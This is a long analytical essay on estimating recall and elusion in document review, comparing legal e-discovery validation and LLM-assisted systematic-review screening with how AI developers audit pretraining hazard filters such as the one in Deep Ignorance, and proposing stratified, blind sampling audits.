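The reviewers' low precision matters for validation because the people who label a discard sample can make the same mistakes. Judging from the numbers of documents the teams produced, the law students reviewing for TREC marked about 3% to 4% of irrelevant documents as relevant, and the professionals marked about 0.3% to 0.5%.

Even rates that low can distort a recall estimate, because relevant documents can be rarer still in a discard pile. In the million-document example, the review found 16,000 relevant documents and left 4,000 among the 950,000 it discarded. A random sample of 2,000 discarded documents would contain about eight relevant ones. If the reader recognises all eight but wrongly marks 1% of the rest as relevant, the sample will seem to contain about 28 relevant documents. That implies 13,300 missed documents and a recall of 55%,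 when the true recall is 80%.

If e is the true elusion rate, s is the share of relevant documents that the reader recognises and f is the share of irrelevant ones that the reader wrongly marks, then on average

measured elusion = e × s + (1 − e) × f

When e is small, f applies to almost the whole sample, so false positives can easily outnumber the real misses. Failing to recognise relevant documents has the opposite effect and raises the estimate of recall. A reader who recognised only four of the eight relevant documents, with no false positives, would put recall at 89%.

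In principle, a team could correct the result by solving for e:

e = (measured elusion − f) ÷ (s − f)

But it would need to know f very precisely. If the sample seems to contain 28 relevant documents and the reader recognises every relevant one, assuming f is 1% gives an estimated recall of about 80%, while assuming 0.5% gives about 65%.

False positives can also make a statistical guarantee almost impossible to obtain. In the example where a team had to read about 1,190 random documents without finding a relevant one, a reader with a 1% false positive rate would wrongly mark about 12 as relevant. The chance of marking none is less than one in 100,000, so the team would almost certainly have to keep reading, however good its recall was.

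A second reading is more practical than a correction formula. Suppose a senior lawyer rereads the 28 marked documents, keeps the eight relevant ones and rejects 18 of the 20 false positives. The recall estimate rises from 55% to 77%. However, rereading only the marked documents can't recover relevant ones that the first reader overlooked, so it can only raise the estimate.

Two independent first readers reduce that problem. If each recognises 80% of the relevant documents, together they should recognise 96%. With a 1% false positive rate each, they would send the senior lawyer about 48 of the 2,000 documents. The gain is smaller if both readers tend to overlook the same documents. The senior lawyer also never sees a document that both reject.

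Blind review deals with a different source of error. A lawyer who knows that a document comes from the discard pile also knows that marking it relevant will count against the review. Mixing discarded documents with selected ones, as in *Broiler Chicken*, hides which pile each document came from. It also makes relevant documents less rare in the set the lawyer reads, which may help the lawyer notice them. Grossman and Cormack cite visual-search experiments in which people made far more errors when the targets were rare.

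Blind review can't correct a reviewer's view of what is relevant, though. If reviewers read the requests too narrowly, as the Federal Trade Commission suspected Uber's of doing, they would mark as irrelevant documents the other side wanted, even in a blind sample, and measured recall could still be high.

### One screener or two

Systematic reviewers often have two people screen each abstract and a third settle disagreements. Double-screening 14,923 abstracts took one review team 189 days, according to Godhwani and Benrimoh (2025) in *LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER*.

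A psychology review gives an idea of what a second screener adds. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig, 2026) compared several ways of screening 1,131 records about the social meaning of gaze. A scoping review maps the research on a broad subject, so its criteria often need more interpretation than those of a drug review. The lead reviewer screened every record, and four trained student assistants divided the same records among themselves. The lead reviewer and the assistants agreed on 72.8% of the records.

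Of 316 records later confirmed as eligible, the lead reviewer had kept 262 (83%) and the students 260 (82%). Together they had kept 310 (98%). Keeping every record that either side wanted left more full texts to read, 57% of the collection instead of 42% to 45%.

The 98% is probably too high. The reviewers looked for eligible records only among those that the lead, the students or one of two language models had kept, so a record that all four rejected couldn't count as missed. Figalová and colleagues call this partial verification bias. The overlap between the lead and the students gives a rough idea of how many eligible records both missed. Both kept 212, the lead alone kept 50 and the students alone kept 48. If their misses were independent, both would have missed about 11 eligible records (50 × 48 ÷ 212), compared with the six that the models helped to identify. The true number could be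 higher if some records were hard for everyone to judge.

The lead reviewer also made all the final eligibility decisions, which may have favoured her own screening. Before the comparison began, she had removed 4,160 of the 5,291 records by reading only their titles. Nobody measured how many eligible records were lost at that stage, so even finding every eligible record among the remaining 1,131 would not establish recall for the full set.

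### Language models as screeners

The most encouraging results for language models come from reviews with clear criteria. *TiAb Review Plugin* describes a test of Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash on 16,645 records from five reviews about treating sepsis and related conditions. The prompt told the model to include a record when in doubt. Recall ranged from 94% to 100% across the reviews, and the model missed four of the 259 relevant records overall. The lowest recall came from a review in which it missed one of 16 relevant records. Precision was only 2% to 15%, but the model excluded 49% to 88% of the records.

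Newer models did not have higher recall with the same instructions. On a separate set of 1,993 records about animal models of depression, Gemini 3.0 Flash had 96.1% recall. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the latest version tested, had 88.9% recall but higher precision (72% compared with 53%). The model gave each record a probability of inclusion, and lowering the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.05 raised its recall to 97.5%. A team that changes models therefore needs to reset the cut-off using records that people have labelled.

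Godhwani and Benrimoh had more mixed results when they tested models available in 2025 on two psychiatry reviews. The smaller review had 821 abstracts and 63 studies in its final version, and the larger had 7,741 abstracts and 71 final studies. GPT-5-mini selected all 63 studies in the smaller review but only 57 of the 71 in the larger one. GPT-5, a larger model, selected 57 of the 63 and 37 of the 71. Rewriting the criteria to favour inclusion raised Grok 4 Fast's result on the larger review from 31 studies to 60, but also raised the number of abstracts it wrongly selected from 159 to 1,896.

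Godhwani and Benrimoh also asked each model to state its confidence in every decision. If a model is well calibrated, about 90% of the decisions it makes with 90% confidence are right. A team could then send uncertain abstracts to a person and leave the rest to the model. They measured calibration with expected calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and actual results, and the Brier score, which is the average squared gap. Lower is better for both. GPT-5-mini had an expected calibration error of 0.53 on the smaller review, even though it found every final study.

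Having a second model check the first improved calibration scores. On the larger review, pairing Grok 4 Fast with GPT-5-nano gave Brier scores of 0.03 to 0.05, compared with 0.30 to 0.82 for single models. But the pair found only 31% to 44% of the studies in the final review. A good Brier score is no more reassuring than high accuracy when relevant studies are this rare. Fewer than 1% of the abstracts belonged in the review, so a model that rejected every one with 99% confidence would have a Brier score of about 0.009 without finding any relevant studies.

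Figalová and colleagues found that recall also differed with how the records were submitted. GPT-5.4 kept 82.6% of the eligible records when it received the records in files of about 100, much like a single human screener. When it received all 1,131 at once, it kept 66.8%. A recall figure for one set-up therefore shouldn't be applied to another just because both use the same model, although the comparison doesn't prove that file size caused the difference.

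They also ran the 100-record version twice with the same instructions. The two runs agreed on 91.7% of the records and had almost the same recall. But 29 eligible records were kept in one run and rejected in the other, so whether a study was included in the review could depend on which run the team used.

Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd (2025), in *LLM4SCREENLIT*, reviewed how researchers report such tests. Only seven of the 29 papers they examined gave complete counts of right and wrong decisions. To illustrate the problem, they describe a review in which 172 of about 4,500 articles were relevant. One model was 96.2% accurate but found none of the 172, while another was 91.8% accurate and found 82.

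They recommend reporting all four counts (true and false positives, true and false negatives) and giving priority to lost evidence, which is 1 minus recall. For ranking models, they suggest the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how closely a model's decisions match the labels:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP and TN are the true positives and negatives, and FP and FN the false ones. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. But this measure doesn't account for how much worse it is to miss a relevant study than to read an irrelevant one. In the same review, the model that found 82 relevant articles and another that found only 47 both scored 0.29. Madeyski and colleagues therefore add a weighted version, and suggest weighting a missed study ten times as heavily as a false positive. In one collection of 9,695 articles, the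 most accurate model missed 63.3% of the relevant evidence, while the model with the best weighted score missed 5.8%.

They also advise counting any record a model can't classify as a positive, since a person will have to read it, and checking whether the model might have seen the test data in training. These rules are sensible, and the full counts are the most useful because readers can apply their own weights to them. But all the measures are calculated as if the human labels were correct, so an eligible study that the model finds and both human screeners missed counts as a false positive.

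### Checking one model with another

Human labels are expensive as well as imperfect, and a second model could label the validation sample for much less. The sepsis test cost about $0.001 per record. At that price, labelling 50,000 discarded abstracts would cost about $50, compared with $75,000 for a person paid $1.50 per abstract. Samples that large would make it much easier to check reviews in which relevant documents are rare.

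The first difficulty is false positives. In the five sepsis reviews, the model wrongly kept between 10% and 50% of the irrelevant records. At those rates, a sample of 2,000 discarded records would produce roughly 200 to 1,000 false positives, so a person would have to read the flagged records before anyone could use them to estimate recall.

The second difficulty is that two models may miss the same records. The results from Figalová and colleagues can be used to see how much this matters. GPT-5.4's first run kept 261 of the 316 eligible records and missed 55, a recall of 83%. Suppose another screener had checked every record that run discarded, and a person had then confirmed which of the flagged records were eligible.

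| Who checks the discarded records | Records flagged | Eligible records recovered | Estimated recall of the first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, second run | 55 | 15 | 95% |
| Gemini 3 | 327 | 34 | 88% |
| Student assistants | 155 | 35 | 88% |
| Lead reviewer | 155 | 46 | 85% |

A review with 83% recall would have appeared to have 95% if the second run of GPT-5.4 had been used to check it. The second run missed 40 of the 55 eligible records that the first run missed. If their misses had been independent, both runs would have missed only about nine of the same records. The 91.7% agreement between the runs therefore partly reflects shared mistakes and is not proof of accuracy.

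Gemini 3 was a much better check and recovered almost as many eligible records as the students, but it flagged more than twice as many records for a person to read. The lead reviewer may have done better partly because she made the final eligibility decisions. These results also come from one review on one subject, and the models might share fewer mistakes where the criteria are clearer. The risk is still greatest when the model under test also does the checking, because it has already rejected every record in the discard pile.

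A model can reasonably do the first reading of a large validation sample if it differs from the model under test and a person decides on everything it flags. It shouldn't supply the final labels unless people have measured its errors on the same collection. A good result on another collection isn't enough, since GPT-5-mini's recall was 100% in one psychiatry review and 80% in another. To measure how many relevant records the checking model misses, people would have to do another elusion test by reading a random sample of the records it rejected. If relevant records are rare, this second sample must also be large.

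## How developers measure what hazard filters miss

A developer filtering AI training data may have to sort hundreds of millions of documents, so models do nearly all of the labelling. The developer discards the documents the filter selects and trains a model on the rest, whereas lawyers keep the documents they select. The training data therefore corresponds to the lawyers' discard pile, and elusion is the share of it that is hazardous.

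O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) describe one such filter in detail in *Deep Ignorance*. They wanted to know whether a language model trained without text on dual-use biology (knowledge with both beneficial and dangerous applications) would still lack that knowledge even if someone later tampered with the model. They trained several models from scratch, first on about 410 million web documents (pretraining) and then on about 89 million documents with more scientific text (annealing). One model was trained on unfiltered data, and the others on data filtered in different ways.

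### A keyword list, then a classifier

To build the keyword list, O'Brien and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta language model, extract technical terms from 15,231 scientific papers on the target subjects and then check whether each term was relevant to biological risk. They dropped terms that were too common in ordinary biology papers, which left 6,178.

A document with fewer than two of these terms goes straight into the training data, and no person or classifier examines it. This happened to 91.58% of the pretraining documents, or about 375 million.

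The filter sends any document with two or more terms to a classifier, which O'Brien and colleagues had trained on 198,184 labelled documents. The classifier scores the document in chunks, and the filter removes the whole document if any chunk scores above a threshold. The researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little, and set the threshold at 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1, which removed about 5% of the annealing documents. A stricter version skips the classifier and removes every document with two or more terms, which came to 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the annealing documents.

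The classifier checks only the documents that the keyword list flagged, and it can return them to the training data. The whole filter therefore can't have higher recall than the keyword list.

### Where the 98% comes from

O'Brien and colleagues report that the keyword list has a recall of 98%, with a precision of 58% on one test set and 44% on a larger one. They give no such scores for the classifier. The larger test set had three kinds of document:

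| Test documents | Hazard-related | Other | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers and other texts supplied with a benchmark | 2,444 | 7,483 | The benchmark's creators |
| Rewritten versions, as lectures, exams or articles | 7,338 | 5,401 | The original text's label |
| Web documents | 1,027 | 6,637 | Llama 3.3 70B |

The benchmark is WMDP. Its biology questions test knowledge that is related to biological threats but harmless in itself. Subject experts developed the benchmark, and its creators also supplied the collection of papers.

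The keyword list had already flagged all the web documents in the test, so it could not miss any of them. The published percentages confirm this, because the list missed about 194 hazard-related documents both without the web documents (98.02% recall on 9,782 documents) and with them (98.21% on 10,809). Including the web documents raised recall slightly but did not show how many hazardous web pages contain fewer than two of the terms.

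The 98% therefore applies to scientific papers and rewritten versions of them. The list had an advantage on both, because its terms came from other papers in the same collection. O'Brien and colleagues recognised that hazardous knowledge might also appear in news articles or lecture transcripts, and added the rewritten versions to make the test more varied. But they told the model to keep all technical terminology in the lecture versions. A test that preserves the technical terms can't measure how often the list, like the STAIRS searches, misses documents that describe a subject in other words.

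The missing confidence interval matters much less, because sampling error on 9,782 documents is about 0.3 percentage points either way, or 0.6 if only the 2,444 original papers count as independent. The larger uncertainty is how well the papers represent the web, which a confidence interval would not include.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), by Shilov and colleagues, repeats the figure without these qualifications. It says that O'Brien and colleagues' "hazardous biology classifier" achieves 44% precision at 98% recall, but those are the keyword list's results.

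### The documents nobody sampled

O'Brien and colleagues did not measure the filter's accuracy on the data they used to train the models, citing "the significant challenge in labeling large amounts of data". They looked at a few randomly chosen documents that the filter had removed, though this can't show what it missed. Several had obviously been removed by mistake, including a report on oil prices during the pandemic, an article about a cancelled basketball tournament and a programmer's question about protecting code.

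Their figures do allow a rough estimate of how many hazard-related documents the strict filter would have missed at a given level of recall. Llama labelled about 75,000 of the web documents that the keyword list had flagged and classed 11% as hazard-related. If those documents were typical, the filter removed about 34.5 million pretraining documents, of which about 3.9 million were hazard-related. The table shows the estimate for three levels of recall, and how many of the missed documents a random sample of 2,400 retained documents would contain on average.

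| Recall | Hazard-related documents missed | Elusion | Expected in a sample of 2,400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 80,000 | 0.02% | 0.5 |
| 80% | 980,000 | 0.26% | 6 |
| 50% | 3.9 million | 1.05% | 25 |

A sample of 2,400 documents is too small to confirm 98% recall, so labelling enough would indeed have been a challenge. But 2,400 would usually have been enough to distinguish 98% from 50%, if the labels were very accurate. A reader who wrongly marked 1% of harmless documents as hazardous would add about 24 false positives, almost as many as the real misses at 50% recall.

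Someone else could still draw this sample by running the filter again and reading a random selection of what it keeps. O'Brien and colleagues withheld the filtered data as a precaution, but they published the original training data and their filtering code. The plaintiffs in *Schulte v. LinkedIn* had no comparable access to LinkedIn's documents.

### Judging the filter by the trained model

O'Brien and colleagues instead inferred the filter's recall by testing the models' knowledge after training. They first removed some weaknesses from the benchmark, where always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. They excluded 405 questions that three other models could answer correctly from the choices alone, which left 868. They also used a second format, with 1,076 questions, in which the model never sees the choices together and its answer is the choice to which it assigns the highest probability.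 Guessing would score 25% in either format.

| Filter in pretraining | Filter in annealing | Multiple choice | Answers scored separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% |
| Keywords | Keywords | 35.4% | 24.4% |
| Keywords | Keywords and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords | 36.8% | 25.2% |

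After filtering, average scores on general benchmarks stayed within two percentage points of the unfiltered model's. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the fall to nearly random performance on the hazard questions suggests "sufficiently high recall".

Their argument resembles the case for stopping a medical review once its conclusion is stable. The scores are good evidence that the filter removed most of what a model of this size needed to answer the benchmark's questions, but much weaker evidence about recall. The strict filter removes everything the version with a classifier removes, and more, so its recall must be at least as high. Yet the model whose data was filtered by keywords alone in both training stages did worse than the next model in the table on one format and better on the other. Differences this small could easily be chance, so the benchmark can't show which filter missed more.

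Some of the benchmark's questions also came from papers in the collection that supplied the keyword list, so a subject missing from that collection could be missing from both the filter and the test. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that they adopted the benchmark as their target and did not try to define which knowledge a model should lack. The benchmark therefore has the same role as the senior lawyer's judgement of relevance in a document review, and anything it leaves out can't count as a miss.

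They tested the filter harder by fine-tuning the finished models, which means training them further on a smaller collection. If missed documents had left the models with knowledge that the benchmark didn't bring out, training on related text might quickly restore it. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of such training, on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words), much longer than models with earlier safeguards had. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't restore the knowledge either. These results are better evidence than the benchmark scores alone that the models had learned little from missed documents, though they rely on the same benchmark. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning could reverse the effects of filtering at low cost in models that learn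 from protein sequences instead of text.

### What other developers report

O'Brien and colleagues wrote in 2025 that several leading developers, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, had mentioned filtering harmful content from pretraining data. None had given precise details of what they filtered, how much they removed or how they evaluated the result.

Anthropic published its own experiment that August. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes using a classifier to remove harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data, then training models from scratch. The paper reports that accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33% relative to random guessing, while useful capabilities remained. For example, if guessing scored 25% and an unfiltered model scored 40%, cutting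 the 15-point difference by a third would leave the filtered model at 35%.

That 33% can't be converted into a recall figure, because the same filter, with the same recall, can give different percentages on different tests. By the same calculation, O'Brien and colleagues' strict filter removed 42% of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing on multiple-choice questions, but all of it when the test scored answers separately.

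*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), by Neil Rathi and Alec Radford, also measures the effect on the model. Their method filters individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. They report that, with filtering, a model with 1.8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) needed 7,000 times as much computing power to learn the same amount about medicine. They also found that filtering was more effective in larger models, so results from small models don't necessarily overstate its benefits.

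Some descriptions focus on what the filter was meant to remove. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists the removal of duplicates, sexual or otherwise "not safe for work" content, and personal information. It leaves tailored detection of "individual harms" to future filtering. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a keyword filter for text about AI, which its developers used to study how such text affects a model's behaviour. They gave recall priority over precision, and the filter flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data. But flagging a large share of the data is not evidence of high recall, because badly chosen keywords could flag just as much text and still miss most of the target.

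### A random sample with machine labels

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tested their classifier on a more representative sample. They also used medicine as a substitute for hazardous knowledge. A language model labelled 50,000 documents drawn at random from the whole collection, voting five times on each, and Glarou and Jaggi split them into sets for training, adjusting and testing the classifier. The sample therefore included documents that the classifier would leave in the training data, so the test could reveal missed documents of the kind that O'Brien and colleagues' web sample had excluded.

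Glarou and Jaggi summarise the classifier's accuracy with F1, a single score that combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The classifier's F1 score was 0.78, which could mean 64% recall with perfect precision, perfect recall with 64% precision, or anything between. The developers chose the cut-off for this test to maximise F1, but their filter used a different one, removing the documents with the highest medical scores until it had taken out 20% of the text. The filter's recall was probably higher than the classifier's recall in the test, though the F1 score isn't enough to calculate by how much.

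The language model's test labels were imperfect too. Glarou and Jaggi labelled 300 documents by hand, and the language model scored an F1 of 0.89 against their labels. If the classifier made the same error as the language model, that error would count as a correct decision.

In this experiment, the model learns from any documents the filter missed during ordinary training. A second defence periodically trains the model to become worse at predicting some of the removed documents. Because it doesn't use the missed documents, it can counteract them only if its effects extend beyond the documents it does use. Glarou and Jaggi did not vary the classifier's quality, and they list its errors and any medical specialties it missed among the unresolved questions. They also used the same classifier to choose some of the text for evaluating the model, so that part of the evaluation may miss the same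 kinds of text as the filter. Separate medical benchmarks and a collection of research papers reduce this problem but don't cover everything.

Earlier findings conflict on how much labelling errors matter. Glarou and Jaggi report that Rathi and Radford found token-level filtering still effective with inaccurate labels if the model had enough training. *Beyond Data Filtering*, by contrast, describes an alternative to filtering that confines hazardous knowledge to a removable part of the model. It cites evidence that this can work when developers identify only half of the harmful examples, "a scenario where data filtering fails".

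### An experiment with deliberate misses

Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, varied the number of missed examples directly, though in fine-tuning instead of pretraining. They wanted to teach models a desired behaviour, such as answering in French, from a dataset in which most examples also showed an unwanted one, such as writing in capital letters. They paired about 3,750 mixed examples with an instruction that asked for the unwanted behaviour, so that the model would associate that behaviour with the instruction. They paired 250 clean examples with ordinary instructions and repeated each about five times.

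They then replaced some of the clean responses with mixed ones, as if a classifier had missed the unwanted behaviour. Leakage measures how strongly the model shows that behaviour without being asked, on a scale from 0 to 100. The table gives averages over six combinations of model and behaviour. The recall figures are based on example counts, with each example counted once.

| Clean group that was really mixed | Recall of the sorting | Leakage |
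|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 22.4 |
| 5% | 99.7% | 29.7 |
| 25% | 98.4% | 43.8 |
| 50% | 96.8% | 58.9 |

Leakage more than doubled when mixed examples were placed in the clean group, even though a classifier making these errors would still have had about 97% recall. Recall stayed high because mixed examples vastly outnumbered clean ones. Dymkiewicz and colleagues varied the percentage of the supposedly clean group that was mixed, which corresponds to elusion. Placing clean responses among the mixed examples had little effect on leakage.

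The proportions are very different in pretraining. In the rough calculation for *Deep Ignorance*, even 50% recall would leave only about 1% of the retained documents hazard-related. The experiment didn't test elusion that low, and its leakage scores can't predict what a pretrained model would learn from missed documents. The experiment also concerned behaviours, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering affects these differently from precise scientific knowledge. It does show that a few missed examples can matter when they make up a large part of the supposedly clean data.

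Dymkiewicz and colleagues chose the errors at random, and they warn that a real classifier may repeatedly miss subtle examples or particular subjects. For hazardous knowledge, that pattern could matter more than the overall miss rate. If the 2% of documents that a filter misses includes nearly everything on one subject, the model can learn that subject almost as well as it would from unfiltered data.

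### Compared with a court-ordered validation

The closest counterpart in *Deep Ignorance* to the sample ordered in *City of Rockford* would be a random sample of the 375 million documents with fewer than two keywords. Without such a sample, O'Brien and colleagues can't estimate end-to-end recall, and their 98% figure applies only to the test documents. Glarou and Jaggi sampled their whole collection, but they report F1 instead of the recall of the filter they used.

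The *Broiler Chicken* order also required an expert to label documents blind. Experts created the benchmark behind O'Brien and colleagues' test, but the language model that had helped write the keyword list also labelled the real web documents. Glarou and Jaggi checked their language model against 300 documents they had labelled themselves. In both studies, the people who built the filter also tested it.

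The same order required disclosure of the missed documents found in the sample. O'Brien and colleagues published examples of documents that their filter removed, but they don't describe the roughly 194 hazard-related test documents that the keyword list missed. If most of those were exam questions and articles with few technical terms, the list's recall on ordinary web pages would probably be lower than the 98% measured on the test documents.

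## What hazard filtering could borrow, and where the comparison fails

Lawyers have written procedures for much of what is missing from the published tests of hazard filters. The Future Society/IEEE's *Model Protocol for Electronically Stored Information (ESI)* (2023) is a draft agreement that the two sides of a lawsuit can adapt, and it includes sample sizes and pass marks. Grossman and Cormack (2020) set out a similar plan in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*. The legal and statistical rules here come from these two works and from Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's work on audits. None of the three discusses hazard filters, so what the rules would require of a filter developer is an inference.

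The Model Protocol grew out of an attempt to apply four conditions that IEEE, an engineers' association, set out for trusting AI: effectiveness, competence, transparency and accountability. Meeting them in a lawsuit requires evidence that the review worked, people who know how to measure this, disclosure where, and only where, trust requires it, and named individuals who answer for the results. A filter developer could adopt all four conditions as they stand, but the detailed procedures need more adjustment.

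### From the raw corpus to the missed documents

A recall figure is hard to interpret unless the developer says which set of documents it was measured on. The Future Society/IEEE distinguish the collected set (everything a party has gathered) from the review set (what remains after culling). A party may remove duplicates, system files and emails repeated in later messages without further tests, but if it culls by search term, it has to sample what it removed.

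In legal review, a keyword cull that discards a responsive email deprives the other side of it, but a quality filter that discards a hazardous web page does no harm, because the page never reaches the model. The developer has to worry about pages that enter the training data unchecked, either because a keyword list let them bypass the classifier or because someone added a collection later. The audit should therefore cover everything the model will train on, plus everything the hazard filter removed.

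The developer would then take a separate sample from each group of documents that the filter treated differently. Grossman and Cormack recommend sampling 400 documents marked responsive, 400 that human reviewers rejected and 1,600 that the software excluded, plus another 1,600 that keywords excluded if a keyword search came first. Separate samples also help show which part of the filter to fix. If the classifier kept most of the missed documents, it needs a lower threshold or more training, but if most never reached the classifier, the keyword list needs more terms.

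The samples also have to produce one recall estimate for the whole process, because the model trains on hazardous documents missed at any stage. The Future Society/IEEE protocol tests the keyword cull and the review separately by default. The cull passes if the excluded documents contain no more than a tenth as many responsive documents as the retained ones, which means a recall of at least about 91%. The review passes at 75% recall. A process that barely passed both tests would have an end-to-end recall of 0.91 × 0.75, or 68%. The protocol also lets parties combine the samples into an end-to-end estimate, as a court ordered in *In re Diisocyanates Antitrust Litigation* (2021).

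Specialists in the hazardous subject would label the samples blind, using a definition written beforehand. Under the Model Protocol, the producing party discloses the names and qualifications of the people in charge. A developer could publish the labellers' qualifications but withhold their names if the subject made that advisable.

The developer must also decide before the audit what will happen if the filter fails. Under Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's rules, the filter and the audit procedure must both be final before anyone sees a label, and a redesigned filter normally needs a fresh sample. The Future Society/IEEE are more lenient when the misses share an identifiable feature, because the party can repair that part of the process and test only the repair. If the misses are widespread and varied, they require a full repeat.

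A developer could follow both rules by limiting what it claims. If it added keywords for one overlooked subject, it could use a narrow test to show that the filter now catches that subject, but it would need a new random sample to report a new recall figure. Timing also matters more than in a lawsuit, where a party that discovers missed emails can hand them over late. A developer can't simply remove missed documents from a model after training, so the audit has to finish before training starts.

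The developer should not be able to draw several samples and report only the most favorable one. Under an optional safeguard from The Future Society/IEEE, the producing party discloses the identification numbers of the sampled documents before anyone reads them. The Justice Department goes further by choosing among several samples itself. For a filter, the developer could first fix the list of documents and the filter's decision on each, and an outsider could then supply the random numbers that determine the sample.

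### Testing the filter before using it

Grossman and Cormack distinguish vetting a tool, by testing it on earlier collections with known answers, from validating a particular review. They compare this to surgery, where a surgeon's good record with past patients doesn't replace checking on the current one. The 98% recall in *Deep Ignorance* is a vetting result, so it can help a developer choose a keyword list but can't validate the filtered data.

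Good vetting needs shared test collections. For one TREC exercise in 2016, six professional reviewers spent six weeks labelling emails from Jeb Bush's time as governor of Florida, and their labels were nearly complete for 34 topics. Anyone can now test review software against those labels. A similar collection for hazard filters could use a harmless subject, such as medicine, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

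Vetting could also show whether a filter depends too heavily on particular words. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari describe a stress test that starts from a random sample of relevant documents. A procedure chosen in advance produces variants of each document, such as paraphrases, and the tester counts the documents with at least one variant that goes undetected. If none of 300 documents has such a variant, the tester can say with 97.5% confidence that no more than 1.2% of relevant documents would have one. The result applies only to variants produced by that procedure. For a hazard filter, the most useful variants would replace technical terms with ordinary words, unlike the lecture versions in *Deep Ignorance*, which kept the technical terms.

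The 300 documents must represent all hazardous documents, including those the filter would miss. Using only documents the filter had already caught would make the test too easy. But if one document in a thousand is hazardous, finding 300 hazardous ones by random sampling means reading about 300,000 documents. A test on examples from outside experts would take less work, though it wouldn't support the same guarantee. The Future Society/IEEE let the requesting party suggest up to 500 training documents, including invented ones, and the other side must disclose whether it used them.

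### A validation on 100 million documents

Suppose a developer filters 100 million documents with a keyword list and then a classifier. The list sends 10 million documents to the classifier, which removes 1 million and keeps 9 million. The other 90 million go straight into the training data. The developer draws samples of the same sizes as in *Broiler Chicken*, and experts label them blind.

| What the filter did | Documents | Sampled | Hazardous in sample | Estimated hazardous |
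|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 1,000,000 | 500 | 40 | 80,000 |
| Escalated but kept | 9,000,000 | 500 | 1 | 18,000 |
| Never escalated | 90,000,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |

Estimated end-to-end recall is

80,000 ÷ (80,000 + 18,000 + 0) = 82%

This estimate is above the 75% mark in the Model Protocol, but it depends heavily on the experts having found no hazardous documents in the last row's sample. Each document in that sample represents 45,000 others, so finding a single hazardous one would have lowered estimated recall to 80,000 ÷ 143,000, or 56%.

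Finding none doesn't show that there are none. At 95% confidence, the share of hazardous documents in the last group could be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/2,000) = 0.15%

That is about 135,000 documents, and recall would then be 80,000 ÷ 233,000, or 34%. If the experts might miss up to a fifth of the hazardous documents they read, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's correction divides the limit by 0.8, raising it to about 168,000.

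Even the 34% figure depends on treating the estimates for the other two groups as exact. The same method can cover all three groups at once by dividing the 5% risk of error equally among them. If the labels are perfect, this calculation shows that the filter removed at least 56,000 hazardous documents, and missed at most 108,000 that it escalated and at most 184,000 that it didn't, so guaranteed recall is only 16%.

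A developer that reported only the 82% would mislead readers. The Future Society/IEEE accept a single estimate for the 75% test only if its margin of error is reasonably small. They make calculating that margin optional, but require the party to disclose the six numbers needed to calculate it. That may be enough in a typical lawsuit, but a filter's developer should include the interval in the headline result.

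Taking the first two rows as exact, the developer could guarantee 75% recall with a larger sample. The sample would have to show that the last group contains no more than about 8,700 hazardous documents, which would require about 31,000 random documents, none of them hazardous. At a minute each, one expert would need about 13 weeks to read them. Guaranteeing 80% would require about 135,000 documents. A more efficient audit might need fewer than 31,000, but by Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's minimum it would still need at least 9,300 on average if both error rates were 5%.

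These numbers depend on how rare hazardous documents are, so a corpus ten times larger with the same share of them would not need a larger sample. In the invented corpus, about one document in a thousand is hazardous. The Future Society/IEEE recommend sampling 3,400 discarded documents when the prevalence is unknown and 12,050 when it is below 1%. In that range, they expect only half of the possible results to have a margin of error within ten percentage points, and the worst margin is 56 points. If a sample of 12,050 documents from the last group contained no hazardous ones, the 34% would rise to about 66%.

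The developer could also divide the last group and sample the riskier part more heavily, which Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari call a stratified audit. Suppose 5 million of the 90 million documents contain exactly one keyword, just short of the number needed for escalation. In a separate sample of 2,000 of these, each hazardous document found would represent 2,500 documents instead of 45,000, so the estimate would be much steadier if most of the misses were there. The other 85 million would still need a large sample, because even if a sample of 2,000 contained no hazardous documents, there could still be up to about 127,000 among them.

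The *Broiler Chicken* design therefore carries over to filters, but its sample sizes do not.

### Why the legal and medical targets don't carry over

The Future Society/IEEE defend 75% recall partly because several documents often record the same fact. A lawyer needs to find only one of those documents, but a developer may need to remove nearly all of them, so repetition is a reason to require higher recall from a filter. Suppose a dangerous fact appears in three documents and the filter has an independent 80% chance of catching each. The chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. If the fact appears in 20 documents, the chance is 99%, and even a filter with 98% recall would let at least one through 33% of the time. These aren't probabilities of harm, because a model may not learn a fact from one surviving copy.

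The protocol's test of missed documents needs the same correction. Lawyers ask whether each missed document is important and whether it is unique, meaning that its information appears nowhere in the documents they found. They ask about uniqueness because the other side loses nothing when a missed email repeats one already produced. In hazard filtering, a missed web page leaves its information in the training data even if the filter removed every other copy. A developer should therefore ask only whether each missed page is important.

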